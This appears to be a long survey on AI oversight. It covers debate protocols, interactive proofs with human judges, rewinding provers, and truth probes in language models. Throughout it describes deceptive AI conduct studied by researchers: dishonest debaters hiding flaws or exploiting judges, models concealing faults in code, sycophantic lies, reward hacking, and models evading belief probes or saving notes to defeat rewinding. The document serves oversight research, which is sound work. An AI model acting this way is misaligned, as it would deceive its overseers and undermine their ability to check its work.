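A program can't always determine whether a contract is fair or whether a complaint describes something dangerous. People can judge such things one at a time, but this takes too long when a question depends on thousands of judgements. Suppose a company has 10,000 customer complaints, and the question is whether most of them describe a safety hazard. Someone who spends five minutes on each would need 833 hours to answer that one question. A model could read all the complaints and report an answer, which researchers would like to confirm with a few hours of human reading.

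Computer scientists treat the human reader as an oracle, because nobody can inspect how a person reaches a verdict. The rest of the computation is an ordinary program that sends questions to the oracle and continues with the answers. A database or the web can also be an oracle.

### Why sumcheck cannot consult a person

Near the end of sumcheck, the verifier evaluates a polynomial at numbers such as 7, 10 and 20. Suppose part of the formula is a person's verdict on whether a complaint is serious, where x₁ is 1 if the complaint mentions an injury and 0 if it doesn't, and x₂ does the same for a fire. A person can judge a complaint that mentions an injury and no fire, but no complaint corresponds to x₁ = 7 and x₂ = 10, so there is nothing to judge. If the verdict were a formula, the verifier could use the rules for "and", "or" and "not" to compute a value at those numbers, but nobody can write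 a person's judgement as a formula.

The verifier could instead build a polynomial from the person's answers. If the person finds a complaint serious whenever it mentions an injury, a fire or both, the four answers fit x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which is 48 at (7, 10) modulo 101. If the person made an exception for complaints that mention both, the polynomial would be x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which is 79 at the same point. One different answer changes the result, so the verifier needs all four. If a complaint takes 100 bits to describe, the verifier needs 2¹⁰⁰ answers. The prover could offer the value at (7, 10), but the verifier couldn't check it. Guan and colleagues note that the theorems about interactive proofs still hold if a trusted source can answer questions about such a polynomial, as Aaronson and Wigderson proved in 2009.

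A proof method relativizes if its guarantees still hold when the computation, the prover and the verifier can all consult an oracle, whatever the oracle is. Neither sumcheck nor the theorem IP = PSPACE relativizes. Chen and colleagues report that the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute thinks a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety, because human checkers behave like oracles.

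The team offers this as a rule of thumb and accepts that someone may find a useful exception. It is meant for cases where the checker is a person or something similarly opaque. If people can write the verifier as a program, as Amit and colleagues did for common divisors, methods such as sumcheck are still available. Relativizing isn't sufficient either, because an oracle that everyone can consult represents the limits of human judgement but not those of the AI model.

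No efficient method with a single prover can work for every computation that consults an oracle. Chen and colleagues attribute this result to Barbara, Chiesa and Guan and explain the idea behind it. If the question is whether the number of hazardous complaints among 10,000 is odd, a prover can reverse the answer by misreporting one verdict. If the verdicts follow no pattern, the verifier has to read 9,900 complaints to have a 99% chance of finding the lie. To avoid this, researchers can add a second prover that looks for the lie, or choose questions that don't depend on every verdict.

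### Two debaters and one judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a person decides who wins. For example, debater A claims that a factory has a safety plan with an adequate response to every emergency. A names the plan, debater B names an emergency, A describes the response, and an expert judges whether the response is adequate. If the claim is true, A can choose a plan that lets it answer anything B raises. If the claim is false, B can find an emergency that defeats whatever plan A chose.

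The expert judges only one finished case and never has to consider a value such as 7. Every question in PSPACE can take the form of a game like this, and this still holds if the rules for deciding the winner consult an oracle, so two competing provers can settle any PSPACE question with any oracle. But as in the game descent between two candidate features, the result depends on one side being right and playing well, so a debate can reach the wrong verdict if the debater with the correct answer misses a move.

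In the 2018 theorem the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the honest one may need it to find its moves. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited power. The simplest version works like this:

1. A carries out the whole computation, predicts the human answer wherever the computation needs one, and records every step.
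2. B looks for a mistake and points to one step.
3. The verifier checks that step alone, asking a person if it involves a judgement.

A lists 10,000 predicted verdicts for the complaints. If the prediction for complaint 4,217 is wrong, B points to it and a person spends five minutes reading that complaint. The verifier doesn't have to read the rest of the list. This version also uses cross-examination, which means questioning separate copies of a debater that can't see each other's answers.

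A loses on any wrong prediction, even one that makes no difference to the majority. That is unreasonable when people disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a version in which A predicts probabilities. In their example, a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A leaves out one study and estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its method. If B disputes this, the verifier asks a number of people, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

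Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore assumes a number K such that, if no probability shifts by more than one percentage point, the chance of a final "yes" shifts by less than K points. The number of human answers needed grows with K² but doesn't depend on the length of the computation. Even with K = 1, the published protocol checks for discrepancies as small as 1 in 600, and with its constants, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million answers. If an error of ten percentage points were acceptable, 265 answers would give 99% confidence.

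Both versions require A to write out an argument that people could check from beginning to end, given enough time. Neither works for a model that can't break down how it reached its answer into steps small enough for a person to check.

### When neither side can find the flaw

Debaters can avoid writing everything out by splitting a claim into parts and examining only the part that B disputes. But a dishonest debater can then hide a flaw where nobody can find it.

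Suppose that in August 2026, a month before anyone factored RSA-260, debater A claims that it is prime. Both debaters know that the claim is false, because a quick test can show, without finding a number's factors, that it is not prime. A divides the possible divisors up to the square root of RSA-260 into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but B can't tell which. If B guesses, A divides the chosen range into 1,000 smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. B's chance of guessing correctly all the way down to the divisor is less than one in 10¹²⁹. An argument like A's is called an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had arisen naturally in experiments.

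In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), B only estimates how likely the various combinations of answers are and no longer has to find the flaw. Here B can estimate that exactly one of the 1,000 ranges contains a divisor, and that each range is equally likely to be that one. Each of A's claims then has a 99.9% chance of being true, although they can't all be true. A has to pick a claim and say whether B's estimate for it is too high or too low, and earns a reward in proportion to B's error. Unless A can find the divisor, it will almost certainly pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so A gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw. The debate continues with the chosen claim until a person can judge what is left.

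The same caution penalises some correct arguments. If the number really were prime, an honest A could offer the same 1,000 ranges and B could give the same estimates. Each estimate would again be off by only 0.1 points, so A would earn almost nothing. The protocol cannot distinguish these two cases, so it rejects both arguments.

The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For the divisor ranges, ρ is 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a count of drug studies in which two thirds find that the drug works. With 300 studies, 50 of the 200 favourable ones would have to change to remove the majority. If those 50 are chosen at random, each favourable study changes with probability 1/4 and the conclusion always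 changes, so ρ is 4.

An honest prover must also know the answer to every part of its argument. Neither condition is necessary for soundness. For any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low with a limited amount of extra computation. The bound on this computation grows steeply with q, the number of parts in each split, because it contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is 32,768 for five parts and about a billion for ten.

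The July 2026 version corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, whose definition of stability didn't support the proof. Under the corrected theorem, if training reaches an approximate equilibrium, the prover answers correctly on all but a small fraction of the questions it was trained on. This guarantee is only about averages, so the outcome of one debate doesn't prove that its answer is correct, and researchers who want labels would have to trust the training process as well as the judge.

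### How well debate works in practice

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested debate on 507 people and several AI judges. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One asked whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported early research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three turns of up to 100 words each. In a comparison called consultancy, one copy argued for one answer, which could be wrong, and the judge could ask it questions.

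| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

The researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief, so the low starting scores are partly due to the design. Debate helped people overcome that belief, but 57.6% accuracy is still not far above guessing. By the earlier formula, choosing between two candidate features takes about 399 labels if the labels are wrong 42.4% of the time and the errors are independent. But the errors probably follow whatever people find persuasive, and so would a feature that tracks human opinion.

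Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar judges, a minority that was right gave up its answer more often than a minority that was wrong corrected its answer. The effect reversed in panels that mixed different kinds of judges.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems, where a computer can check the judge's verdict. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score was macro-F1, which averages how well it recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises incorrect ones. Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairs of models and made no measurable difference in the other two.

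Debate helped when the critic was clearly better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the criticism. In the two critic-judge pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the disagreement. In the other three, the judge mainly became less likely to accept wrong solutions, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, since removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation of when debate helps as a hypothesis, because they tested only five pairs.

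Training models to debate has also had mixed results. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work in which this training reduced reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly), and other work in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### Why a robust question needs only one prover

Debate requires an honest opponent. Chen and colleagues remove this requirement for robust questions, whose answers stay the same when a small fraction of the human judgements change.

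In the complaints example, the prover lists a verdict for each complaint, marking 6,000 as hazards and 4,000 as non-hazards. If most complaints are actually not hazards, at least 1,000 of these verdicts must be wrong. A person who reads 44 complaints chosen at random then has a 99% chance of finding at least one error. Reading 44 complaints takes less than four hours, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000.

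Once the list of verdicts is fixed, the remaining claim is that an ordinary program, given that list, produces the stated answer. The program needs no human judgement, so the standard methods for checking a computation apply.

Checking human judgements is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose reviewers first decide which complaints concern brakes, then judge only those complaints for danger. A dishonest prover could alter a few of the earlier answers to suit its later ones. Chen and colleagues therefore have the prover send a short checksum of the answers at each stage before the checking begins, and prove that everything it reveals later matches the checksums. Each stage needs its own proof, so the number of human judgements grows with the number of stages. Another version avoids this growth by committing the prover to all the answers with a single hash, but it is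 secure only if the prover can't break the hash function.

Their other result requires an oracle that can answer questions about a low-degree polynomial, such as a database that someone has extended in this way, but it doesn't need robustness. The prover commits to a polynomial G that lists the questions and a polynomial F that lists the answers. If any answer is wrong, F(u) differs from the oracle's answer to G(u) at almost every u, so the verifier can catch the error with a single query at a random u. A person can't serve as this kind of oracle, for the same reason they can't take part in sumcheck.

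### Rewinding the model

Guan and colleagues prevent the prover from changing its list by saving and restoring its state, rather than by using checksums or hashes. Researchers can do this with an AI model that they run on their own computers. As soon as the model has worked out its verdicts, the verifier saves the model's state, asks about complaint 12, restores the saved state, and asks about complaint 507. The model answers the second question with no memory of the first.

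The saved state therefore fixes the model's answer to every question the verifier might ask, as though the model had already written out the whole table. Cross-checking two separated provers has a similar effect, but it catches a changed answer only some of the time, whereas rewinding makes the change impossible. Rewinding loses this advantage if the model can save notes in a file or anywhere else that the verifier doesn't restore.

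The look-ups in the timing test came from an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that used only six of an image's non-blank pixels and was right for 59.4% of random selections. A program ran the classifier on many such selections from one image and reported whether more than half of its answers matched a given digit. As the number of selections grew from 256 to 2²⁶ (about 67 million), the median number of times the verifier queried the classifier stayed between 74 and 80.

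These numbers follow from the robustness of the programs, meaning the fraction ε of answers that can change without affecting the result. The median ε was between 0.30 and 0.32. The verifier makes t checks, where t is the smallest number for which (1 − ε)ᵗ is at most 2⁻⁴¹. This gives 80 checks for ε = 0.30 and 74 for ε = 0.32, regardless of how many selections there are. A 1% chance of missing a false result would be acceptable for most labels, and would take only 13 checks at ε = 0.31.

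Rewinding also saves the prover work. Guan and colleagues adapted the Flock argument system, and their prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster than the original. It doesn't have to hash its tables or finish computing entries that nobody reads. It can also use smaller numbers, because a cheating prover gets only one attempt in each conversation.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their digit experiment proves little. They selected images with clear majorities, and the program only counted votes. The verifier could have estimated the result without a prover by sampling about as many selections itself. A prover would help more with closer votes. If 60% of a large set of complaints described hazards, a random sample would need about 130 complaints to identify the majority with 99% confidence, compared with 44 when checking a prover's list. If 51% did, the numbers would be about 13,500 and 459.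 The protocol is meant for programs that process the answers further or use them to choose new questions, but they didn't test any such programs. They also ignored the computation needed to save and restore the prover, although restoring a real model means copying its state each time.

### Checkers who make mistakes

These proofs assume that the verifier carries out each check correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* drops this assumption. Let q be the largest probability that a false claim passes a check that someone carries out correctly, and let c be the smallest probability that the person does so. A false claim then passes with probability at most

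1 − c(1 − q)

For example, if a correct check exposes a false claim half the time and the person is 90% reliable, a false claim passes with probability at most 55%. The person accepts the claim after enough checks in a row have passed, and rejects it as soon as one fails. If the model always gives a true claim the support it needs, a soundness error of 1% has these consequences:

| Reliability of the checker | Checks that must pass | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
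|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 100% |
| 99% | 7 | 93% |
| 90% | 8 | 43% |
| 70% | 11 | 2% |

Unreliable checkers mainly cause true claims to fail. Researchers can keep false labels rare by asking for a few more checks, but they may also lose most of the true labels. Splitting the work into smaller checks helps only if people make far fewer mistakes on the smaller checks.

The value of c also has to hold after every possible conversation, even an hour-long one in which the model is charming and persuasive. The paper takes c as given instead of measuring it. Its simulations used AI models in both roles, so they provide no estimate of c for people.

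### Which questions are robust?

Chen and colleagues list this as an open question. Counts with clear majorities are robust, including many questions about whether most of the evidence supports something, but claims about every item in a long list are not. Chen and colleagues introduce their work with the example of a legal contract in which every passage must be correct, and a single bad clause would make the claim that the contract is correct false. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras mention governments and companies that lost millions because of misplaced commas.

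Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make more tasks robust, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. For a long contract, simple repetition protects against individual mistakes, but it doesn't make the task robust, and it makes a dishonest prover's lie harder to find by random sampling. Suppose 11 people judge each of 10,000 clauses, and all 11 find the same clause unfair. The prover can make the contract look fair by changing six of the 110,000 answers, or about 0.005%. With one reader per clause, it would have to change one answer in 10,000, or 0.01%.

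If B points to the bad clause in a debate about the contract, a human has to judge only that clause, but B has to be able to find it. Prover-estimator debate doesn't solve this problem, because an argument that needs all 10,000 clauses to be fair is also highly unstable. Researchers could instead ask whether at least 99% of the clauses are fair, which a random sample can support, but that is a different question and needs its own label.

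### What a label means when the judge defines correctness

Every method that treats a person as an oracle defines the "correct" answer as the one the computation would produce if people answered every question in it. The methods protect against a model that misreports human judgements, but they can't correct those judgements.

Suppose 55% of the complaints describe hazards, but reviewers overlook a fifth of the hazards because they lack the engineering knowledge to recognise them. They would find hazards in only 44% of the complaints. An honest prover would report that most complaints are harmless, every spot check would pass, and the label would be false. Asking more reviewers who lack that knowledge wouldn't help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is sometimes wrong.

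In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by contrast, the claim is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. For example, a conference schedule either contains a clash or doesn't. A person's mistake therefore counts as an error in carrying out the check. This gives the label a firmer meaning, but the approach only works for questions whose answers don't depend on human judgement.

An accurate label for the complaints would therefore be "these reviewers would find a hazard in most of the complaints". Such a label can still help to choose between features. A feature that tracks people's first impressions might fail to match it, because nobody's first impression reflects 10,000 complaints. A feature that tracks what people would conclude after reading everything would match every label of this kind, including the false one about hazards the reviewers overlooked. Engineers could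 show that this label was wrong by dismantling the products.

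## Do checkable questions tell us anything about questions nobody can check?

Engineers can dismantle a product to find out whether it is dangerous, but some questions have no comparable test. Suppose a company wants to know whether a two-year plan to develop a cobalt-free battery will work. It can find out by carrying out the plan, but it needs the answer before it spends the money. Or suppose the company wants to know whether an AI model is hiding a fault in a large program it wrote. If reviewers find a fault, they still have to show that the model knew about it. If they find none, the program may be sound, or the fault may be too subtle for them.

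Nobody can supply a trusted label for either question when the company needs it, so researchers would have to choose a feature using other questions and then rely on what it indicates about these two. That is more reasonable if the other questions are close to these, but "close" can mean several things.

### Three ways for a question to be close

A checkable question can resemble the target question in difficulty, if its answer takes as much computation to work out, in subject, if it is also about batteries or faults in programs, or in what makes an answer right. A claim about a prime factor is right if the factor divides the number evenly. Whether the claim about the battery plan is right will depend on two years of laboratory results. Whether the claim about the hidden fault is right depends partly on what the program does and partly on what the model represents about it.

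A checkable question can be close to an uncheckable one in one way and distant in another. Until September 2026, nobody could work out the second-to-last digit of RSA-260's larger factor, but that question has nothing to do with batteries and arithmetic alone settles it. The question of whether last year's plan for a similar battery worked is close in subject and in what makes the answer right. But people in the industry may know the answer, so a feature that tracks informed opinion would match the label.

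The table gives, for each method, a checkable question near each target:

| Method | How hard the questions can be | Near the battery plan | Near the hidden fault | What makes the answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Hard to solve but easy to check | Can all the experiments fit into 18 months of laboratory time? | Does some input crash this program? | A schedule or an input that passes the check |
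| Interactive proof | As hard as counting solutions or winning games | How many such schedules are there? | Does the program run without crashing on every 100-bit input? | Logic and arithmetic |
| Spot check | As hard as a computation that someone has already run | Did the data analysis produce the reported figure? | Did the program pass a billion tests? | The steps of a given program |
| Costly run after the question | As hard as the budget allows | Will a simulated battery survive 1,000 charges? | Will the program fail any of the next billion random tests? | The outcome of the run |
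| Human judgement | Thousands of judgements combined | Would most reviewers find the steps of the plan sound? | Would reviewers who read every line find a fault? | What the reviewers would conclude |

Of the three methods, interactive proofs can check the hardest questions, but those questions must be written as exact formulas. They could at least verify claims that a program has no fault of a certain kind, which a single crashing input can never do. Spot checks mainly reduce the work needed to produce labels.

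A question is more like the battery plan if the computation that answers it is run after the question is asked, because nobody knows the result in advance. Researchers could follow the same order with real experiments. They could ask the model whether a new electrode will survive 100 charges, record every candidate feature, and then charge the electrode 100 times. A laboratory result would settle both the checkable question and the target.

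Reviewers can discuss any subject, but their conclusions don't affect whether the battery works. This matters even more for the hidden fault, because reviewers will miss it if it is hidden well.

None of the questions in the table is about what information the model has. Researchers can get labels for such questions by planting a fault, such as by training a model to give wrong answers in certain circumstances. They then know when its answers are wrong, but a fault that arises on its own may look different inside the model.

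### Two features that fit every label

Suppose two candidate features agree on every question anyone can check but disagree about the battery plan. Every trusted label then fits both or neither, so the labels don't change the odds between them. A few dozen labels were enough to choose between candidates earlier because researchers could label questions on which the candidates disagreed, but these two disagree only on questions that have no labels. The clearest example of a candidate that labels can't distinguish from the right one is the feature that tracks what the checking procedure would output.

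The usual reply is that such features are complicated, and that a model may contain only a few simple ones. A feature that is right about factors, planets and chess but follows popular opinion about battery plans would have to depend on which questions people can check, and working that out would rarely help a model predict text. A simpler wrong feature, such as "what a person would say", follows the same rule everywhere, so it is likely to be wrong on some checkable questions too. If it is wrong on 5% of them, checking it on 90 randomly chosen labelled questions will reveal an error with 99% probability.

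Hänni makes a related argument that when researchers search for a concept by its logical structure, some convoluted concept will nearly always satisfy whatever conditions they write down. He suggests searching only among the features that a model has learned because they are useful, which should exclude most convoluted concepts.

This reply relies on a prior judgement about what models contain. Suppose researchers think the feature they have found is 20 times as likely to track truth everywhere as to track it only where people can check. A million matching labels would rule out other possibilities but leave the odds between these two at 20 to 1.

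Training can also produce a simple feature with this behaviour. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one model on an equal mixture of maths problems and conversations. A program checked the maths answers, and the conversations were scored by a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. A feature that predicted the reward would match the truth on the maths problems and people's preferences in the conversations. It would be a single quantity, with no separate component to detect which questions are checkable. The training method used a second network to predict the reward, so a network can clearly learn to do this.

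The experiment with Alice, who answers wrongly only about companies, is a small example from real activations. Farquhar and colleagues used labels on other topics to decide which end of each probe's direction meant "true". Those labels could not separate the probes that had learned her answers from those that had learned the truth. However, the prompt had described Alice's habit, so the model did not have to invent the exception. Two simpler methods that ignore the consistency rule mostly gave the correct answers.

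### From easy questions to hard ones

Researchers can measure how well a probe fitted on one set of questions works on another if they know the answers to both. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In an early experiment, reported in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule accepted a sum if its first digit was one too high, so 37 + 15 = 62 counted as true. They trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve tasks.

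The probes were fitted only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so the labels were consistent with both "what is true" and "what the model will say". On Bob's prompts these differ, and probes in the middle layers usually still tracked the truth.

To measure this, Mallen and colleagues used a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers to set a floor for AUROC and a probe trained on Alice's correct answers to set a ceiling. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When they fitted it on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75%, for an average AUROC of just under 0.8. Recovery varied widely between tasks, with 81% for addition but 49% for subtraction.

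They also built a detector that used no examples of Bob's behaviour. It learned the usual pattern of probe outputs on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of 0.95.

The results for the hidden fault are encouraging, because a feature selected using labels from prompts where the fault was inactive often stayed accurate when the fault was active. But the training had changed the models only slightly, and a single name triggered the mistakes. Mistakes that a model learns throughout its training might change its internal representation of the truth as well as its answers.

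*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* later found that a small increase in difficulty can be enough to make a probe fail. It used statements about where cities are, which kept the required facts the same while changing the number of steps. A probe fitted on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored only 0.57 on five-city lists. A probe fitted on five-city lists scored 0.82, so the activations did contain information about the answer, but fitting a probe on the easier labels had not produced the right direction.

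Arithmetic showed the same pattern. Probes fitted on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two, and probes fitted on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. Harder statements were also longer, which may explain part of the decline. The four models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

### From one kind of truth to another

In the same experiments, changing the subject hurt performance less. A probe fitted on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" scored 0.96 on simple statements about cities, including negated statements and pairs joined by "and". The score rose to 1.0 when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. For that model, then, formal labels could be used to find a feature that also works on easily recalled facts about the world.

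Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that probes transfer better in more capable models. They fitted probes on plain statements about six topics, such as cities and inventors, and tested them on negated versions of the statements. The probes transferred on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B, and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With Llama-3.1-8B, probes fitted on single statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on question-answering tasks. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is far too low a standard for relying on a probe's answer.

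Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, reached a less favourable conclusion after testing 16 models on city locations, medical uses of drugs and word definitions. They report that common probes do not provide a reliable direction that transfers, and sometimes do worse than asking the model. One problem they identify is that a two-way probe has to call every statement true or false. They found that models represent statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", differently from both true and false ones.

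The battery plan may belong in this third group, because the model may not represent the claim that it will work as either true or false. A feature chosen using only true and false labels would still give an answer, but those labels wouldn't show whether the answer meant anything.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* varied what makes a statement right more deliberately. It compared truths of five kinds in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

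- true by definition, such as "A triangle has three sides";
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water;
- logical, such as a valid inference;
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor";
- ethical, such as "I told the jury the correct information".

Probes fitted on any one kind worked well on the others, but they almost completely failed on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To create these lies, the researchers recorded the model's answer to a science or maths question, then asked again while posing as an expert who preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie.

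In another test, the researchers told the model to play a dishonest person, so they labelled a true statement as the dishonest response. A probe fitted on those labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, so it usually ranked a false statement above a true one. Changing which answer counted as right therefore affected the score far more than changing the topic from geometry to Tolkien.

A probe fitted on all the kinds of data together did well on each, including sycophantic lies. So a general direction exists, but labels from ordinary truths were not enough to find it. This is an example of the identification problem, because several directions fit the five kinds of truth but only some also detect sycophantic lies.

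Chat training seems to make this worse. Probes fitted on four of the kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but 0.62 in the chat version. This is discouraging for detecting the hidden fault, which resembles a sycophantic lie because the model's output differs from what it represents internally.

The researchers could predict how well a probe would transfer to new data by measuring the angle between its direction and that of a probe fitted on the new data, adjusted for how much activations vary in each direction. This measure explained 98% of the differences in transfer. But fitting the second probe requires labels for the new data, so researchers can't use this method to predict whether a probe will work on questions nobody can check.

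The study also found that the direction that transfers best may not be the one the model uses. In Llama-3.1-8B, moving activations along directions specific to one kind of truth usually made correct answers slightly more probable relative to wrong ones. Moving them along the general direction had the opposite effect.

### When truth is harder to find than something else

All these experiments used fairly tidy data. Canavan and colleagues looked for conditions that real questions might have but benchmarks usually lack. They tested methods that use no labels. They also fitted a probe on an easy task (comparing the sizes of two numbers) and applied it to harder ones.

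One test used school maths problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. When a character in the prompt agreed with one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than two. The researchers suggest that the character's agreement stands out more in the model's activations than these changes do.

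Another test used lists of computer commands, some of them malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no label-free method detected the malicious ones with an AUROC above 0.75. The probe fitted on number comparisons did not use those examples, so the imbalance did not affect it. It scored 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model. The result on the larger model is an example of an easily checked task helping with a question about hidden harm.

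In the remaining test, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as typical liberal and conservative claims about what society should do. A good method would give the opinions scores near the middle, because they have no objectively correct answer. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but every method's scores were about as confident for the opinions as for the maths.

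No method was reliable under all three conditions. All three might apply at once to a feature for the hidden fault, because faults are rare, the model's user may have expressed an opinion about the program, and some complaints about code are matters of taste.

### Training with checkable rewards

A similar question is whether training with verifiable rewards also improves answers that no program can check. Yin and colleagues separated the effect of the training prompts from that of the reward. Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, and used the same training method and 5,000 prompts. They varied only which prompts they used and how they scored the answers.

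For open-ended conversation, they used AlpacaEval 2, which reports how often a judging model prefers the answers to those of a reference model, with an adjustment for length:

| Training prompts and reward | Correct on a maths test | Preferred in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Maths, checked answers | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Many subjects, checked answers | 77.6% | 35.1% |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
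| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on checked maths answers improved conversation 45% as much as training on conversation directly. General-Reasoner, an earlier model trained from the same starting point on 46 times as many checked questions from many subjects, reached only 30.3%. A model trained only on conversation did almost as well at maths as one trained on maths.

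How much a reward model improved conversation depended largely on the prompts. Switching from checked answers to a reward model raised conversation scores by 4.4 points with maths prompts and by 12.7 with questions from many subjects. Answers to maths problems differ less in ways other than correctness.

But the conversation score measures which answer a judging model rates higher, so it can't show that training on checked answers makes a model more truthful about uncheckable questions. It also measures the model's output, whereas choosing a feature depends on what the model represents. The experiment is still evidence against assuming that having many checkable questions will make up for not having the right kind.

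### Holding some answers back

Researchers can test their method for choosing a feature by pretending that some checkable questions are uncheckable:

1. They collect several families of checkable questions, such as planetary orbits, chess endgames, program outputs and factors of large numbers.
2. They set one family's answers aside.
3. They choose a feature using labels from the other families only. This includes choosing the layer, the wording of the prompt and which end of the direction means "true".
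4. They record the feature's answers for the family they set aside, then reveal the correct ones.
5. They repeat the procedure with each family in turn.

The family they hold back should differ from the others in the same way the real target does. To prepare for the battery plan, they could choose a feature using formal puzzles and simulations, then test it on laboratory experiments that nobody had run when they recorded the activations. To prepare for the hidden fault, they could plant several unrelated faults, choose a feature using some of them and test it on the rest. Mallen and colleagues describe a related approach called sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise the model and experts then judge the result.

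The score should be compared with two others. One is the score of the best candidate feature, chosen with the help of the hidden answers. The other is the base rate, which is the score a trivial feature would get. If even the best candidate scores badly, the method of choosing a feature may not be at fault.

The number of families matters more than the number of questions in each. If the families are an independent random sample from a larger collection and the chosen feature passes every time, then at 95% confidence the method could still fail on up to 45% of the collection with 5 families, 14% with 20, and 5% with 59. Adding questions within a family, such as more chess positions, would not lower these limits.

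Researchers also have to avoid adjusting the method after they see the answers. Once they have used a family of checkable questions to improve the method, that family can no longer stand in for questions nobody can check, and they need a new one.

A failure in this test is informative. For example, the poor score on sycophantic lies shows that five kinds of ordinary truth are not enough to choose a reliable lie detector for that model. A pass is harder to interpret because every family in the test is checkable. The battery plan was not in the collection the researchers sampled from. A feature that differs from the truth only on questions nobody can check would pass no matter how many families the test included.

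Real experiments partly avoid this limitation, because their results are unavailable when researchers record the activations. If a feature correctly predicts many such results, applying it to the battery plan requires less extrapolation. A feature that tracks what people will believe once the results are in would also pass this test, but it would usually serve the company just as well.

Some evidence needs no labels, such as whether a model's internal state stays the same when someone rewords the question. *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially answered correctly. Answers with more stable internal states stayed correct 83.8% of the time when the question changed, compared with 66.3% for the others. But the internal state could be just as stable when an answer rests on a misconception.

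The hidden fault is the harder target. Canavan and colleagues did not study models that deliberately interfere with attempts to read their beliefs. Such a model might represent planted faults in the ordinary way but its own fault differently, and the hold-out test would not reveal this. They also warn that without labels for the real task, a method can fail unnoticed until it causes serious harm. The company will eventually find out whether the battery works, but if the feature wrongly indicates that the program is sound, the company may not find out until the program fails.
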